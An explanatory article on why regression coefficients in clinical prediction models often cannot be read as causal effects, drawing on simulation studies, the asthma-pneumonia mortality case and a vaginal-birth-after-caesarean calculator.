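Age and smoking are confounders of the effect of HIV, and the model includes both. If the diagram is right, b₁ is therefore the total effect of HIV at a given age and level of smoking. HIV is a mediator of the effect of smoking, so b₂ is only a direct effect, which leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. Similarly, b₃ leaves out whatever age does through smoking and HIV. All three are causal effects, but of different kinds, and b₃ is a strange one because it describes a person who ages while their smoking and HIV status stay fixed.

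Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable, U, that affects smoking and stroke. This does not affect b₁, because U is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. But U confounds smoking's effect on stroke, so b₂ is no longer a causal effect at all. U does not confound age, but age's coefficient is also biased, because smoking is a common effect of age and U. Among people who smoke equally, younger ones tend to have more of U, since their age explains less of their smoking.

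A numerical version shows how large the errors can be. Measure age, smoking and U in standard deviations, and let

smoking = 0.5 × age + 0.5 × U + other influences

Age, U and the other influences are independent and normally distributed, stroke is rare, and each standard deviation of U adds 0.6 to the log-odds of stroke. On average, U is 0.67 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of smoking among people of the same age, and 0.33 lower for each additional standard deviation of age among people who smoke equally. Leaving U out of the model therefore raises the smoking coefficient by 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.4 and lowers the age coefficient by 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2.

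| Predictor | True direct effect | Coefficient when U is missing |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoking | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If U were one and a half times as strong, the age coefficient would be zero. The researchers could not fix this by removing smoking from the model, because they need to adjust for smoking to estimate the effect of HIV.

Interactions are also hard to interpret causally. If the coefficient for HIV is larger among smokers than among non-smokers, the model can give the correct effect of HIV in each group, but the difference between the groups may be due to an unmeasured variable U rather than smoking. In that case, quitting smoking would not reduce the effect of HIV.

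Westreich and Greenland suggest printing only the coefficient for the main exposure and listing the adjustment variables in a footnote. Researchers who want the other total effects can fit separate models, one for smoking that leaves out HIV and one for age alone. With U in the diagram, the age model would still estimate the total effect of age, but the smoking model would remain confounded.

*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from DAGitty, a program for analysing causal diagrams, concludes that usually no more than one coefficient in a model can be interpreted as a total effect, and adds that a direct effect can even have the opposite sign to the total effect. In *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) attribute the problem to applying the same adjustments to every predictor in a model, although each may need different ones.

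Carlin and Moreno-Betancur say that no reasonable assumptions make every coefficient in a multivariable model a causal effect at the same time. This claim is too strong for some experiments. If a trial randomises patients to two drugs independently, and neither drug affects the use of the other, both coefficients are total effects. But it is hard to think of an exception among models built from patient records.

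Carlin and Moreno-Betancur discuss an early paper that Carlin worked on, a study of asthma in Tasmanian seven-year-olds. It reported odds ratios of 3.86 for hay fever, 2.04 for eczema and 2.63 for having a mother with asthma, and it called the child's allergic conditions "independent risk factors". If a mother with asthma passes on a general tendency to allergy, hay fever and eczema reflect part of that inherited tendency, and the odds ratio of 2.63 leaves that part out. They now say it is unclear what "independent" meant.

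### Two questions about blood clots

Arnold and colleagues discuss a model built to find the cancer patients most likely to develop a clot. Doctors can watch those patients more closely or give them heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The evidence that heparin works comes from trials, not from the model's coefficients.

Arnold and colleagues contrast prediction with a causal question: how much does chemotherapy raise the risk of a clot? In their diagram, age, sex, tumour site and tumour size are confounders. Doctors consider tumour size when they decide on chemotherapy, for example, and it probably also affects clotting. A model for the causal question has to include these four variables and leave out platelet count, a mediator, regardless of how much each improves its predictions. It should also leave out D-dimer, a marker of clotting, even though the prediction model kept it.

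An unrecorded confounder still distorts the coefficient, so developers of a causal model must consider variables outside the database. Developers of a prediction model can ignore such variables if their predictions are accurate enough. Predictions for new patients can be accurate even when every coefficient is confounded, because accuracy tests the coefficients only together. A causal model therefore needs other checks, such as testing the independences that the causal diagram implies and estimating how much bias an unmeasured confounder could produce.

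Arnold and colleagues also argue that a black box may be less open to causal misreading than a regression, because it does not attach a number to each predictor. This possibility is awkward for advocates of transparent models. Van Geloven and colleagues partly agree with Arnold and colleagues, but warn that the importance scores people calculate for black boxes can lead readers to the same mistake.

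### Treatments in the development data

Most patients whose records go into a risk model were receiving medical care that changed their outcomes. Van Geloven and colleagues examine three ways developers deal with this.

Some risk models include treatment as a predictor. PREDICT, the heart-risk model from New Zealand, does this with blood-pressure drugs. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg and takes such a drug, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If she is entered as not taking the drug, and nothing else changes, the predicted risk falls to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribed the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which itself raises risk and is not in the model. Stopping the drug would not lower this woman's actual risk to 8%.

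Some developers instead use only untreated patients, or only treated ones. This does not help, because it still separates patients by treatment, as including treatment as a predictor does. A version of PREDICT built from untreated people would still give a risk of about 8%. The mistake is common in research on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. In a review of 58 studies of prediction models, all used only patients who received ECMO, but the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it.

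The third approach is to ignore treatment, which changes the coefficients of other predictors. Suppose that without treatment 20% of people with high cholesterol would have a heart attack, compared with 10% of everyone else. The coefficient for high cholesterol is then 0.81. If 80% of the high-cholesterol group start a statin that cuts their risk by a quarter, the group's risk falls to 16% and the coefficient to 0.54. A treatment that halved the risk and reached the whole group would bring the coefficient to zero, and a more effective one would make it negative. Treatment is also the usual explanation for why asthma lowered the predicted risk of death in a pneumonia model, since patients with asthma had received intensive care.

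A predictive clinical model estimates risk under the care that was usual when researchers collected the data. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, did not account for statins that people started during the study. Someone may therefore have a low predicted risk partly because similar people went on to take statins, and withholding the drug on that basis would be a mistake. Using the model can also change who gets treated, and the coefficients then describe a pattern of care that no longer exists.

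### Predicting risk under a chosen treatment

A doctor who is deciding on a treatment needs to know the patient's risk with it and without it. Writing X for the patient's predictors and A for the treatment, an ordinary model estimates

P(event | X, A = a)

the risk among patients with those predictors who happened to receive treatment a. Prediction under intervention aims for

P(event if everyone received a | X)

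In the example of the 200 patients, with no other predictors, the observed risk is 25% with treatment and 18% without. The risk would be 17.5% if all the patients were treated and 30% if none were.

A treatment's predictive coefficient matches its causal effect by design only in a randomised trial, and trials tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, developers need to specify the treatment decision in advance, measure the confounders (including any that will not appear in the final formula), and know when patients started and stopped treatment.

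In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these problems by fitting Cox models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to the records of four million British patients. One example is Jane, an invented 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic pressure of 140. The ordinary model gives her a risk of 17.7% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% if she does not.

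One remedy is to fix the drug coefficient at a value from trials and estimate the other coefficients with it held there. Jane's risk is then 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without them. The trial value must be conditional on the same predictors as the model, because hazard ratios, like odds ratios, are non-collapsible.

This remedy fails at Jane's next visit. Suppose she starts the drugs and her pressure falls to 120. If the doctor enters the new pressure, her risk on treatment becomes 11.1%, lower than the 12.8% she was told to expect. The formula counts the benefit twice, once through the drug coefficient, which is a total effect, and again through blood pressure, which is a mediator. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the pre-treatment pressure in the formula. Her risks are then 13.0% and 17.5% at both visits.

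Their most flexible version has two parts, so the same drug can have one number for predicting risk and another for deciding on treatment. An ordinary prediction model estimates the risk at the first visit, and a drug can keep a positive coefficient there because it is a sign of earlier illness. A separate formula then estimates how any change would affect that risk, using effects from published trials and reviews. Jane's estimated risk starts at 16.9%. It would fall to 10.7% if drugs lowered her blood pressure to 120, or to 12.6% if she took a statin.

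Such predictions are difficult to test because nobody can observe Jane both on and off the drugs. Sperrin and colleagues mainly compared their models with outcomes they had adjusted using the same assumed drug effects, which cannot show whether those effects are right. They also tried to estimate the treatment effects from the records, and some were reversed. They suspect confounding they could not measure, even in such a large database.

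### When one coefficient may be read causally

Arnold and colleagues give three conditions for interpreting a predictor's coefficient as its total effect on the outcome. Together, the other predictors must remove all the non-causal association between that predictor and the outcome, must not remove any of the causal effect, and must not create new associations by adjusting for a collider. Van Geloven and colleagues add that the way patients entered the data must not have created such associations.

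Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo list further assumptions, which we can illustrate with the invented admission model. Its coefficient of 0.10 per regular medicine can be read as a causal effect only if all of the following are true.

- Patients on eight medicines would have the same risk as patients on seven if they took the same number, given equal age and heart-failure status. This is exchangeability, and it fails if those on eight are sicker in other ways.
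- Each kind of patient has some chance of taking more medicines and some chance of taking fewer (positivity). Hardly anyone with heart failure takes none.
- "One medicine fewer" describes a definite change (consistency). Stopping a sleeping pill and stopping a heart drug are different interventions, and one coefficient cannot describe both.
- The medicines came before the conditions the model adjusts for. A patient may have taken a drug for years before the practice recorded heart failure, so the drug could have contributed to it.

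The statistical requirements from earlier sections, such as a small standard error and no distortion from shrinkage or selection, also apply.

The medicines coefficient clearly fails the exchangeability and consistency conditions. A coefficient for one specific drug is much more likely to meet them if the drug is compared with a similar alternative in patients whose doctors could reasonably have chosen either. However, developers would have to design the study around that drug, and doing so would not make the model's other coefficients any easier to interpret causally.

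### Whether causes transfer better to new hospitals

Causes may be worth including in a prediction model even when nobody plans to intervene. If the biological process that leads from causes to disease is the same everywhere, a model based on direct causes should keep working for different patients. A symptom may be a less reliable predictor, since its relation to the disease can depend on how early patients seek help or how a hospital measures it. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to clinical models. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), Piccininni's group would keep only causes of the outcome, while another group also accepts the outcome's direct consequences.

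In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) used simulated patients to test how well models transfer to new populations. They drew a causal diagram, estimated its effects from 1,737 people in an Alzheimer's study, and used it to generate the new populations. When the average age dropped from 73 to 35, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk grew by 0.9 percentage points for a logistic model that used only causes of cognitive impairment, 3.1 points for one that used all the predictors, and 30 points for one that used only consequences, such as brain volume and memory scores. The model with all the predictors still ranked patients by risk most accurately in every population.

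These results support the theory, but the simulation kept the effects of the causes constant in most of the new populations, as the theory assumes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt used real data for 16 prediction tasks, including hospital deaths, readmissions and sepsis. In every task, models with all the available predictors were more accurate in new settings than models with only causal ones. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal predictors also helped. The comparison was uneven in some tasks. The one on hospital deaths had 7,491 predictors, only five of which counted as clearly causal.

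In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that, in three of the non-medical tasks, the supposedly causal predictors were often the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between settings. They suspect wrong labels or unmeasured confounders. In their own simulation, the causal model did worse when the non-causal relations stayed the same and better when those relations reversed. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a similar pattern for smoking and lung cancer. A model with every predictor did slightly better on data similar to its fitting data, but a model that left out a collider did better on trial data.

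The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much hospitals differ. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear regression that causal knowledge helps most when the differences are large. If the candidate models perform almost equally well in the new setting, no method can reliably pick the better one from a small sample of patients there.

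Even where causes transfer better, their coefficients need not be total effects. In a model restricted to direct causes, a cause's coefficient omits the effect it has through other causes, and an unmeasured common cause can still distort the coefficients. A coefficient can also be stable across hospitals without being causal. If every hospital gave the treatment to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and half of each hospital's patients were severe, the misleading coefficient of 0.42 would appear at all of them.

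## Simulation studies in which the true coefficients are known

Nobody knows the true coefficients in patient data, so a surprising estimate is hard to explain. Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models*, used records of 740 patients in Groningen who had radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, which can damage the salivary glands and cause a dry mouth. In a standard logistic regression for dry mouth, the share of one gland that received at least 10 gray of radiation had a coefficient of 0.62, and the share that received at least 30 gray had one of −0.71. The two shares have a correlation of 0.97. The negative sign could be a sampling error, or the second share could be a suppressor variable, and the records alone are not enough to tell which.

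In a simulation, researchers choose the coefficients first. They generate predictor values for simulated patients, calculate each patient's risk from the chosen formula, and randomly assign the outcome using that risk as its probability. They then fit a model to these data and compare its coefficients with the chosen ones. Repeating this with new simulated patients shows how often the estimates are wrong and by how much.

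Simulation studies can judge an estimated coefficient against the one in the generating formula, but researchers can also build data in which they know which predictors are associated with the outcome, or which ones cause it. The same estimate may be right by one of these standards and wrong by another.

### Eight methods for predicting radiotherapy side effects

The final version of the Groningen study, *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* (2022), simulates two complications, dry mouth and difficulty swallowing, which 27% and 14% of the real patients had six months after treatment. The smaller dry-mouth model has seven predictors: age, two indicators of symptoms before treatment, and the mean dose to each of four salivary glands. The larger one adds the shares of each gland that received at least 10, 30 and 50 gray, for a total of 19 predictors.

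Leeuwenberg and colleagues drew the predictor values from a multivariate normal distribution based on the real patients. They took the true coefficients from a ridge regression on the real data. For each set of predictors, they made one version with weaker correlations and one with stronger, and adjusted the true formula so that the complication stayed equally common and easy to predict. Any difference between the two versions should therefore come from the correlations.

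| Complication | Predictors | Events per predictor | Median VIF, weaker correlations | Median VIF, stronger correlations | Recommended sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry mouth | 7 | 23 | 5 | 43 | 315 |
| Dry mouth | 19 | 8 | 5 | 43 | 794 |
| Difficulty swallowing | 13 | 6 | 7 | 43 | 744 |
| Difficulty swallowing | 43 | 2 | 7 | 43 | 2,460 |

Leeuwenberg and colleagues generated 100 samples of 592 simulated patients in each of the eight settings. They fitted every model afresh to each sample and tested it on 10,000 new simulated patients. A standard sample-size calculation recommends more than 592 patients for every model except the seven-predictor one.

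They compared standard logistic regression, the lasso, ridge and the elastic net with four less common methods:

- Principal component regression replaces the predictors with a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations of them.
- Linear autoencoder regression does the same, but chooses the combinations partly for how well they predict the outcome.
- Dropout leaves out a random selection of predictors at each step of the fitting.
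- Non-negative regression forbids negative coefficients for radiation doses, because more radiation to healthy tissue should not prevent complications.

Stronger correlations did not change how well any method ranked patients, as measured by the AUC, or how closely its predicted risks matched the observed risks (its calibration). The methods also differed little from one another, though standard logistic regression was somewhat less well calibrated than the rest. It fell furthest behind, in both calibration and ranking, with 43 predictors and only two events per predictor.

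### Similar predictions from different coefficients

The methods differed much more in how well they recovered the coefficients. Standard logistic regression had the largest average error, followed by non-negative regression and then the lasso. The other five had smaller errors, with no clear difference between them. Standard logistic regression was the only method whose error grew when the correlations became stronger.

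The 2021 version lists the estimates in detail. The table below covers the dry-mouth model with 19 predictors and strong correlations between them. The true coefficients came from ridge regression on the real data, which gave all 16 dose predictors positive coefficients, so zero or negative estimates for these predictors are errors. The last column gives the range that contains 95% of the estimates for the mean dose to the left submandibular gland, which lies under the jaw. The true coefficient for this dose is about 0.06 per standard deviation.

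| Method | Positive | Near zero | Negative | Estimates for one gland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic regression | 54% | 1% | 45% | −1.60 to 1.40 |
| Non-negative regression | 39% | 61% | 0% | 0 to 0.51 |
| Lasso | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 to 0.62 |
| Elastic net | 87% | 12% | 1% | 0 to 0.25 |
| Ridge | 95% | 1% | 4% | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Dropout | 90% | 4% | 6% | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Principal component regression | 93% | 1% | 6% | −0.08 to 0.26 |
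| Linear autoencoder regression | 93% | 1% | 6% | −0.14 to 0.26 |

The signs from standard logistic regression were little better than chance. With weaker correlations, 34% of them were still negative. In the seven-predictor model, 28% were negative with strong correlations and 16% with weaker ones. One reason for the difference is that the larger model divides a similar total among 16 doses instead of four, so each true coefficient is closer to zero and chance can reverse its sign more easily.

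The predictions stayed accurate because the errors in the coefficients cancelled. In the 19-predictor model, the positive dose coefficients from standard logistic regression added up to 5.52 on average and the negative ones to −3.99, a net total of 1.53. For the other seven methods, the net total was between 1.3 and 1.6. As with the two inflammation markers, the predictions depend mostly on the total, which all the methods estimated well. Methods can therefore predict equally well without recovering the same coefficients, or the true ones.

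A coefficient's error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and variance measures how much the estimates differ between samples. For the submandibular dose, the standard logistic regression estimates averaged 0.06, so they had almost no bias. But if they are roughly normally distributed, the range in the table implies a standard deviation of about 0.77. The ridge estimates averaged 0.08, so they had a small bias, but their standard deviation was about 0.06. Their typical error was therefore less than a tenth that of standard regression, though still about the size of the true coefficient.

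Wrong coefficients matter here because hospitals use these models to plan treatment. Planning software can adjust the radiation beams to minimise the predicted risk of complications. If a gland's dose has a negative coefficient, the software can lower the predicted risk by giving that gland more radiation. If the coefficient is zero, sparing the gland does not lower the predicted risk.

Non-negative regression removes the implausible signs but does not find the right coefficients, because it replaces negative coefficients with zeros. It was also the least stable of the eight methods, followed by the lasso, when Leeuwenberg and colleagues checked whether two samples led to the same predictors with the same signs. A doctor who reviewed either model for plausibility might find nothing wrong with the signs and conclude that the omitted doses were harmless.

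Leeuwenberg and colleagues advise against the lasso when correlations are high, and recommend ridge, dropout or one of the two methods based on combinations of predictors. There is a strong case against reading the lasso's zeros as evidence that a predictor doesn't matter. The ranking of methods by coefficient error is less secure, because the true coefficients came from a ridge regression, which favors ridge and similar methods. If only one dose to each gland had mattered, the lasso might have come closer to the true coefficients than ridge.

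### Why penalties are unreliable in small samples

Leeuwenberg and colleagues cite simulations by Riley, Snell and colleagues, which found that penalised methods often improve predictions on average but can perform poorly in small datasets. Developers have only one sample, and a penalty may help little in that sample.

The difficulty is that the strength of the penalty must also be estimated from the sample. One simple rule for a single predictor shows the problem. It multiplies the estimated coefficient b by

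1 − (standard error/b)²

or by zero if this is negative. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.15. A sample that overestimates the coefficient by one standard error gives 0.45, which the rule shrinks to 0.40. A sample that underestimates it by the same amount gives 0.15, which the rule shrinks to zero. The rule shrinks the overestimate too little, and it makes the underestimate worse. With a standard error of 0.03, the corresponding estimates would be 0.33 and 0.27, and the rule would change each by about 1%.

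Cross-validation is a more elaborate way to choose a penalty, but it also depends on the sample. In the 19-predictor dry-mouth model, ridge gave negative signs to an average of 4% of the dose coefficients. The share ranged from 0% to 38% across 95% of the samples, so a developer with an unlucky sample could use ridge and still get six of the 16 signs wrong.

Principal component regression was even less predictable in the seven-predictor model with strong correlations. On average, 6% of its dose coefficients were negative, compared with 28% for standard logistic regression. But its estimates for the submandibular gland ranged from −2.22 to 3.98, a wider range than the −2.04 to 2.82 of standard logistic regression. This is probably because cross-validation sometimes kept all seven combinations of predictors, in which case the method does not reduce the effects of collinearity.

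With fewer events per predictor, cross-validation tended to choose stronger penalties. Surprisingly, this led ridge and the elastic net to select predictors and signs more consistently in the larger models when the correlations were stronger. The stronger penalty makes correlated predictors more likely to share a sign in every sample, even if one of the true coefficients is negative. Consistency between samples is therefore weaker evidence that the signs are correct than it seems, since a method can make the same error each time.

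### Which methods credit a suppressor

The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses association with the outcome as its standard. It replaces patients with images of 8 by 8 pixels, and a logistic regression has to sort them into two classes using the 64 pixel values. The images follow the formula

pixels = λ₁ × signal pattern × class + λ₂ × distractor pattern × distractor + λ₃ × noise

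The class is 1 or −1, and the distractor is a random number unrelated to the class. The signal pattern covers the upper left and lower left corners of the image, and the distractor pattern covers the upper left and upper right. Pixels in the upper right therefore carry no information about the class by themselves, but a model can use them to work out how much of the distractor to subtract from the upper left. This makes them suppressors.

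The three weights λ add up to 1, and λ₁ sets the strength of the signal. Wilming and co-workers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. In each dataset, they used 800 images to fit the model and 200 to test it. The model classified half of the test images correctly when there was no signal and almost all of them when the signal was strongest.

They then applied various explanation methods to the fitted models and measured how well each method separated the pixels associated with the class from the other pixels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

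| Method | How it assigns importance | Result with the strongest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance correction | Covariance of each predictor with the model's output | Close to perfect |
| FIRM | Change in the average output as one predictor varies and the others vary with it | Close to perfect |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution | The covariance correction adapted to neural networks | Close to perfect |
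| SHAP | Division of each prediction among the predictors | Moderate; credited suppressors |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition | Tracing the output back through a network | Moderate; credited suppressors |
| LIME | Coefficients of a simple model fitted around one case | About 0.6; credited suppressors |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling one predictor | About 0.6; credited suppressors |
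| Anchors | A small set of predictors that keeps the prediction the same | Poor; credited suppressors |

The coefficients also assigned importance to the suppressors, the upper right pixels, even when the model was almost always correct. SHAP did too, even though the researchers used a version that allows for correlated predictors. Permutation importance gave the suppressors higher scores than the lower left pixels, which contain the signal without the distractor. Correlation with the model's output performed nearly as well as the best methods, but its performance varied more between datasets.

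The covariance correction's success is unsurprising, because it estimates the signal pattern for data of this kind. The benchmark is more informative about the methods that failed. They fail if an explanation is meant to show association, but not necessarily if it is meant to describe the model, since the model does use the upper right pixels.

The benchmark's designers point out that a suppressor can also mislead a doctor who knows that it has nothing to do with the disease. Seeing it highlighted, the doctor may decide that the model is untrustworthy, even though the suppressor makes the model more accurate.

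### Five similar coefficients and two causes

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, use causation as the standard. They generated data from a known causal diagram in which every effect has a size of 1, and fitted a linear regression with five predictors:

predicted y = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

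The model explains 94.3% of the variation in the outcome (R²). Three of its five predictors, x₃, x₄ and x₅, do not cause the outcome, even though the coefficients are almost equal in size and so suggest that all five predictors are equally important.

It is possible to reproduce these numbers by hand. One structure that gives them is

x₂ = x₁ + noise

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

x₄ = y + x₃ + noise

x₅ = y + noise

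where x₁, x₃ and every noise term are independent and have a variance of 1. The predictors then provide three separate estimates of y: x₁ + x₂, x₄ − x₃, and x₅. Each estimate is off by a noise term with a variance of 1, so the best prediction is their average:

predicted y = (x₁ + x₂ + x₄ − x₃ + x₅)/3

Each coefficient has a magnitude of 1/3, as in the fitted model. Averaging leaves an error variance of 1/3. The outcome has a variance of 6, so R² is 1 − (1/3)/6, or 0.944.

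In this structure, the outcome causes x₄ and x₅, as a blood clot raises D-dimer. The predictor x₃ is a suppressor. It contributes to x₄, and the model subtracts it to remove that contribution.

The coefficients of the true causes are misleading too. Raising x₁ by one unit would raise y by 2, with 1 coming directly and 1 through x₂, yet the coefficient of x₁ is only 0.33. If the model contained only x₁ and x₂, both coefficients would be 1, the correct direct effects, but R² would fall to 0.83. Adding the other three predictors therefore improves the predictions but makes the coefficients worse estimates of causal effects. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would bring the coefficients closer to one third.

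### How far the simulations generalise

The instability in the Groningen simulations depends on the sample size. Ridge estimated the submandibular coefficient from 592 patients. If the variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of patients, standard logistic regression would need roughly 100,000 to match ridge's precision, and a few large databases have that many.

Leeuwenberg and colleagues tested predictions only on new patients whose predictors were correlated as in the original sample, so the reassuring result about predictions applies only to such patients. Their simulated risks also follow a logistic formula exactly, so the results do not show what happens when a model has the wrong functional form or leaves out a confounder.

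The image benchmark and the five-predictor example show that accurate models can have misleading coefficients, but not how often this happens in medicine, because their designers deliberately put the suppressors and the consequences of the outcome into the data. The benchmark's designers say the influence of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. They recommend that researchers run simulations with realistic data from their own field before relying on an explanation.

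## Cases from clinical risk models

Outside simulations, researchers usually discover that they have misread a coefficient only when it conflicts with something else, such as medical knowledge or results from a second group of patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, including a logistic regression and a neural network. It used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died in hospital. There were 46 predictors for each patient.

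Rich Caruana, who worked on that study, returned to the data almost two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that a rule-learning program in the original project had found a lower risk of death among patients with asthma. The logistic regression had also given asthma a negative coefficient. Someone who read that coefficient causally would conclude that asthma protects against death from pneumonia, and a hospital that relied on the model might send patients with asthma home.

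Caruana and colleagues attribute the sign to treatment. They say hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project's researchers then decided not to use their neural network on patients, because nobody could see what other patterns of this kind it had learned. Rejecting it reduced accuracy only slightly, since its AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on these data.

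In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fit a newer kind of model, which gives each predictor its own curve on the log-odds scale and adds a few interactions. This model too gives asthma a negative value, and does the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but call for further investigation before anyone changes the model.

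### How well the intensive-care explanation is documented

The explanation is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it. Caruana and colleagues do not report the size of the original coefficient, the death rates with and without asthma, or the number of patients with asthma who went to intensive care. In the 1997 paper, asthma appears only in lists of predictors, and Cooper and colleagues refer readers to Fine, Hanusa and Lave (1995), *Comparison of a disease-specific and a generic severity of illness measure*, for the coefficients. For the rule-learning program, Caruana and colleagues cite Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, which prints two example rules, neither of them about asthma.

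Another of the 46 predictors could have contributed to the negative sign. It is the number of diseases a patient has, out of a list of ten that includes asthma and chronic lung disease. Asthma therefore affects the log-odds both through its own coefficient and through the count. If each disease in the count added 0.15 to the log-odds and asthma had a coefficient of −0.10, having asthma would raise the log-odds by 0.05. The negative coefficient would mean only that asthma is less dangerous than the average disease on the list. This could not explain the chest-pain result, because chest pain is not in the count. It also could not explain the rule, which compared patients with asthma to patients in general, although a difference in age might.

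The models could also use breathing rate and blood oxygen. Asthma can make these measurements worse, so a patient with asthma may have less severe pneumonia than a patient without asthma who has the same readings. Asthma would then act partly as a suppressor variable, as age did in the blood-pressure example. Finally, the database did not distinguish patients without asthma from those whose records omitted it. If doctors recorded asthma less often in the sickest patients, its coefficient would be too low, as Kurakawa and colleagues suspected for respiratory disease in children.

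None of these possibilities rules out the intensive-care explanation. A table of intensive-care admissions and deaths among patients with and without asthma would help decide between them.

### What to put in place of the asthma coefficient

Caruana and colleagues propose correcting the model by hand. An expert could set the asthma coefficient to zero or make it positive. In the newer model, the expert could delete or redraw the asthma curve. This is much easier than repairing a neural network, but the expert still has to choose a number.

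Suppose the coefficient for asthma is −0.3 and a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 0.7%. Changing the coefficient to zero raises her predicted risk to 0.9%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 1.3%. A hospital that sends home patients with a risk below 1% would send her home if the coefficient were zero but keep her if it were +0.3. Both values are consistent with the medical view that asthma does not protect against pneumonia, so that view does not determine which value to use. Forbidding negative coefficients, as non-negative regression does for radiation doses, would not determine it either.

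The number needed is the risk for patients with asthma who are treated at home, but the database contained only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If intensive care explains the asthma coefficient, this assumption fails for patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues also point out that a trial that randomly sent people with pneumonia home would be unethical.

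A later study by the same group, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), collected more suitable data on 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. It predicted a broader outcome that included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient whom intensive care saved from one of these emergencies would therefore count as a bad outcome rather than a success. This removes part of the problem, although doctors still chose who went home.

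Deleting the asthma term also leaves in place related predictors, such as wheezing, that may reflect some of the same pattern. If the developers refitted the model without asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease could absorb more of that pattern. Caruana and colleagues accept that refitting would change the remaining curves, and they warn against interpreting any of them causally.

The bedside rule from this research gives no points for asthma, which has the same effect as setting its coefficient to zero. Fine and colleagues derived the rule from 14,199 hospital patients in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997). According to Relias Media's *Pneumonia*, the other illnesses they considered were cancer, heart failure, coronary artery disease, stroke, and kidney and liver disease.

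The case supports Rudin's argument that people can find errors in a model they can read. But the researchers found this error because they already knew that asthma should not protect anyone. If good care had reduced the coefficient for heart failure from 0.8 to 0.4, the sign would still have looked right and probably nobody would have objected. Even surprising signs can escape notice. Caruana and colleagues say the researchers on the original project had readable models but did not recognise the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain.

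### Race and ethnicity in a birth calculator

In the asthma case, critics doubted that the coefficient described the patients' underlying risk. A coefficient can also describe past patients correctly and still be a poor basis for advice.

A woman who has had a caesarean can often attempt a vaginal birth in her next pregnancy. If the attempt fails, she needs another caesarean, which carries more complications than a planned one. Grobman, Lai and colleagues (2007), in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, built a calculator to help women and doctors decide. They used the records of 7,660 women who had attempted a vaginal birth at American academic hospitals. The model is

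log-odds of vaginal birth = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × body mass index − 0.671 × (African American) − 0.680 × (Hispanic) + 0.888 × (any earlier vaginal birth) + 1.003 × (vaginal birth after the caesarean) − 0.632 × (recurring reason for the caesarean)

A 30-year-old woman has a body mass index of 25, no earlier vaginal birth, and a first caesarean for a reason that is unlikely to recur. The formula gives her a 75% chance of a vaginal birth if she is white and about 60% if she is African American or Hispanic.

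Read as associations, the two negative coefficients mean that African American and Hispanic women in these hospitals gave birth vaginally less often than white women who matched them on the other predictors. They do not identify the cause. The outcome depends partly on the staff, who decide when to abandon an attempt and operate. The data also include only women who attempted a vaginal birth, and doctors may have encouraged different kinds of women in each group to try.

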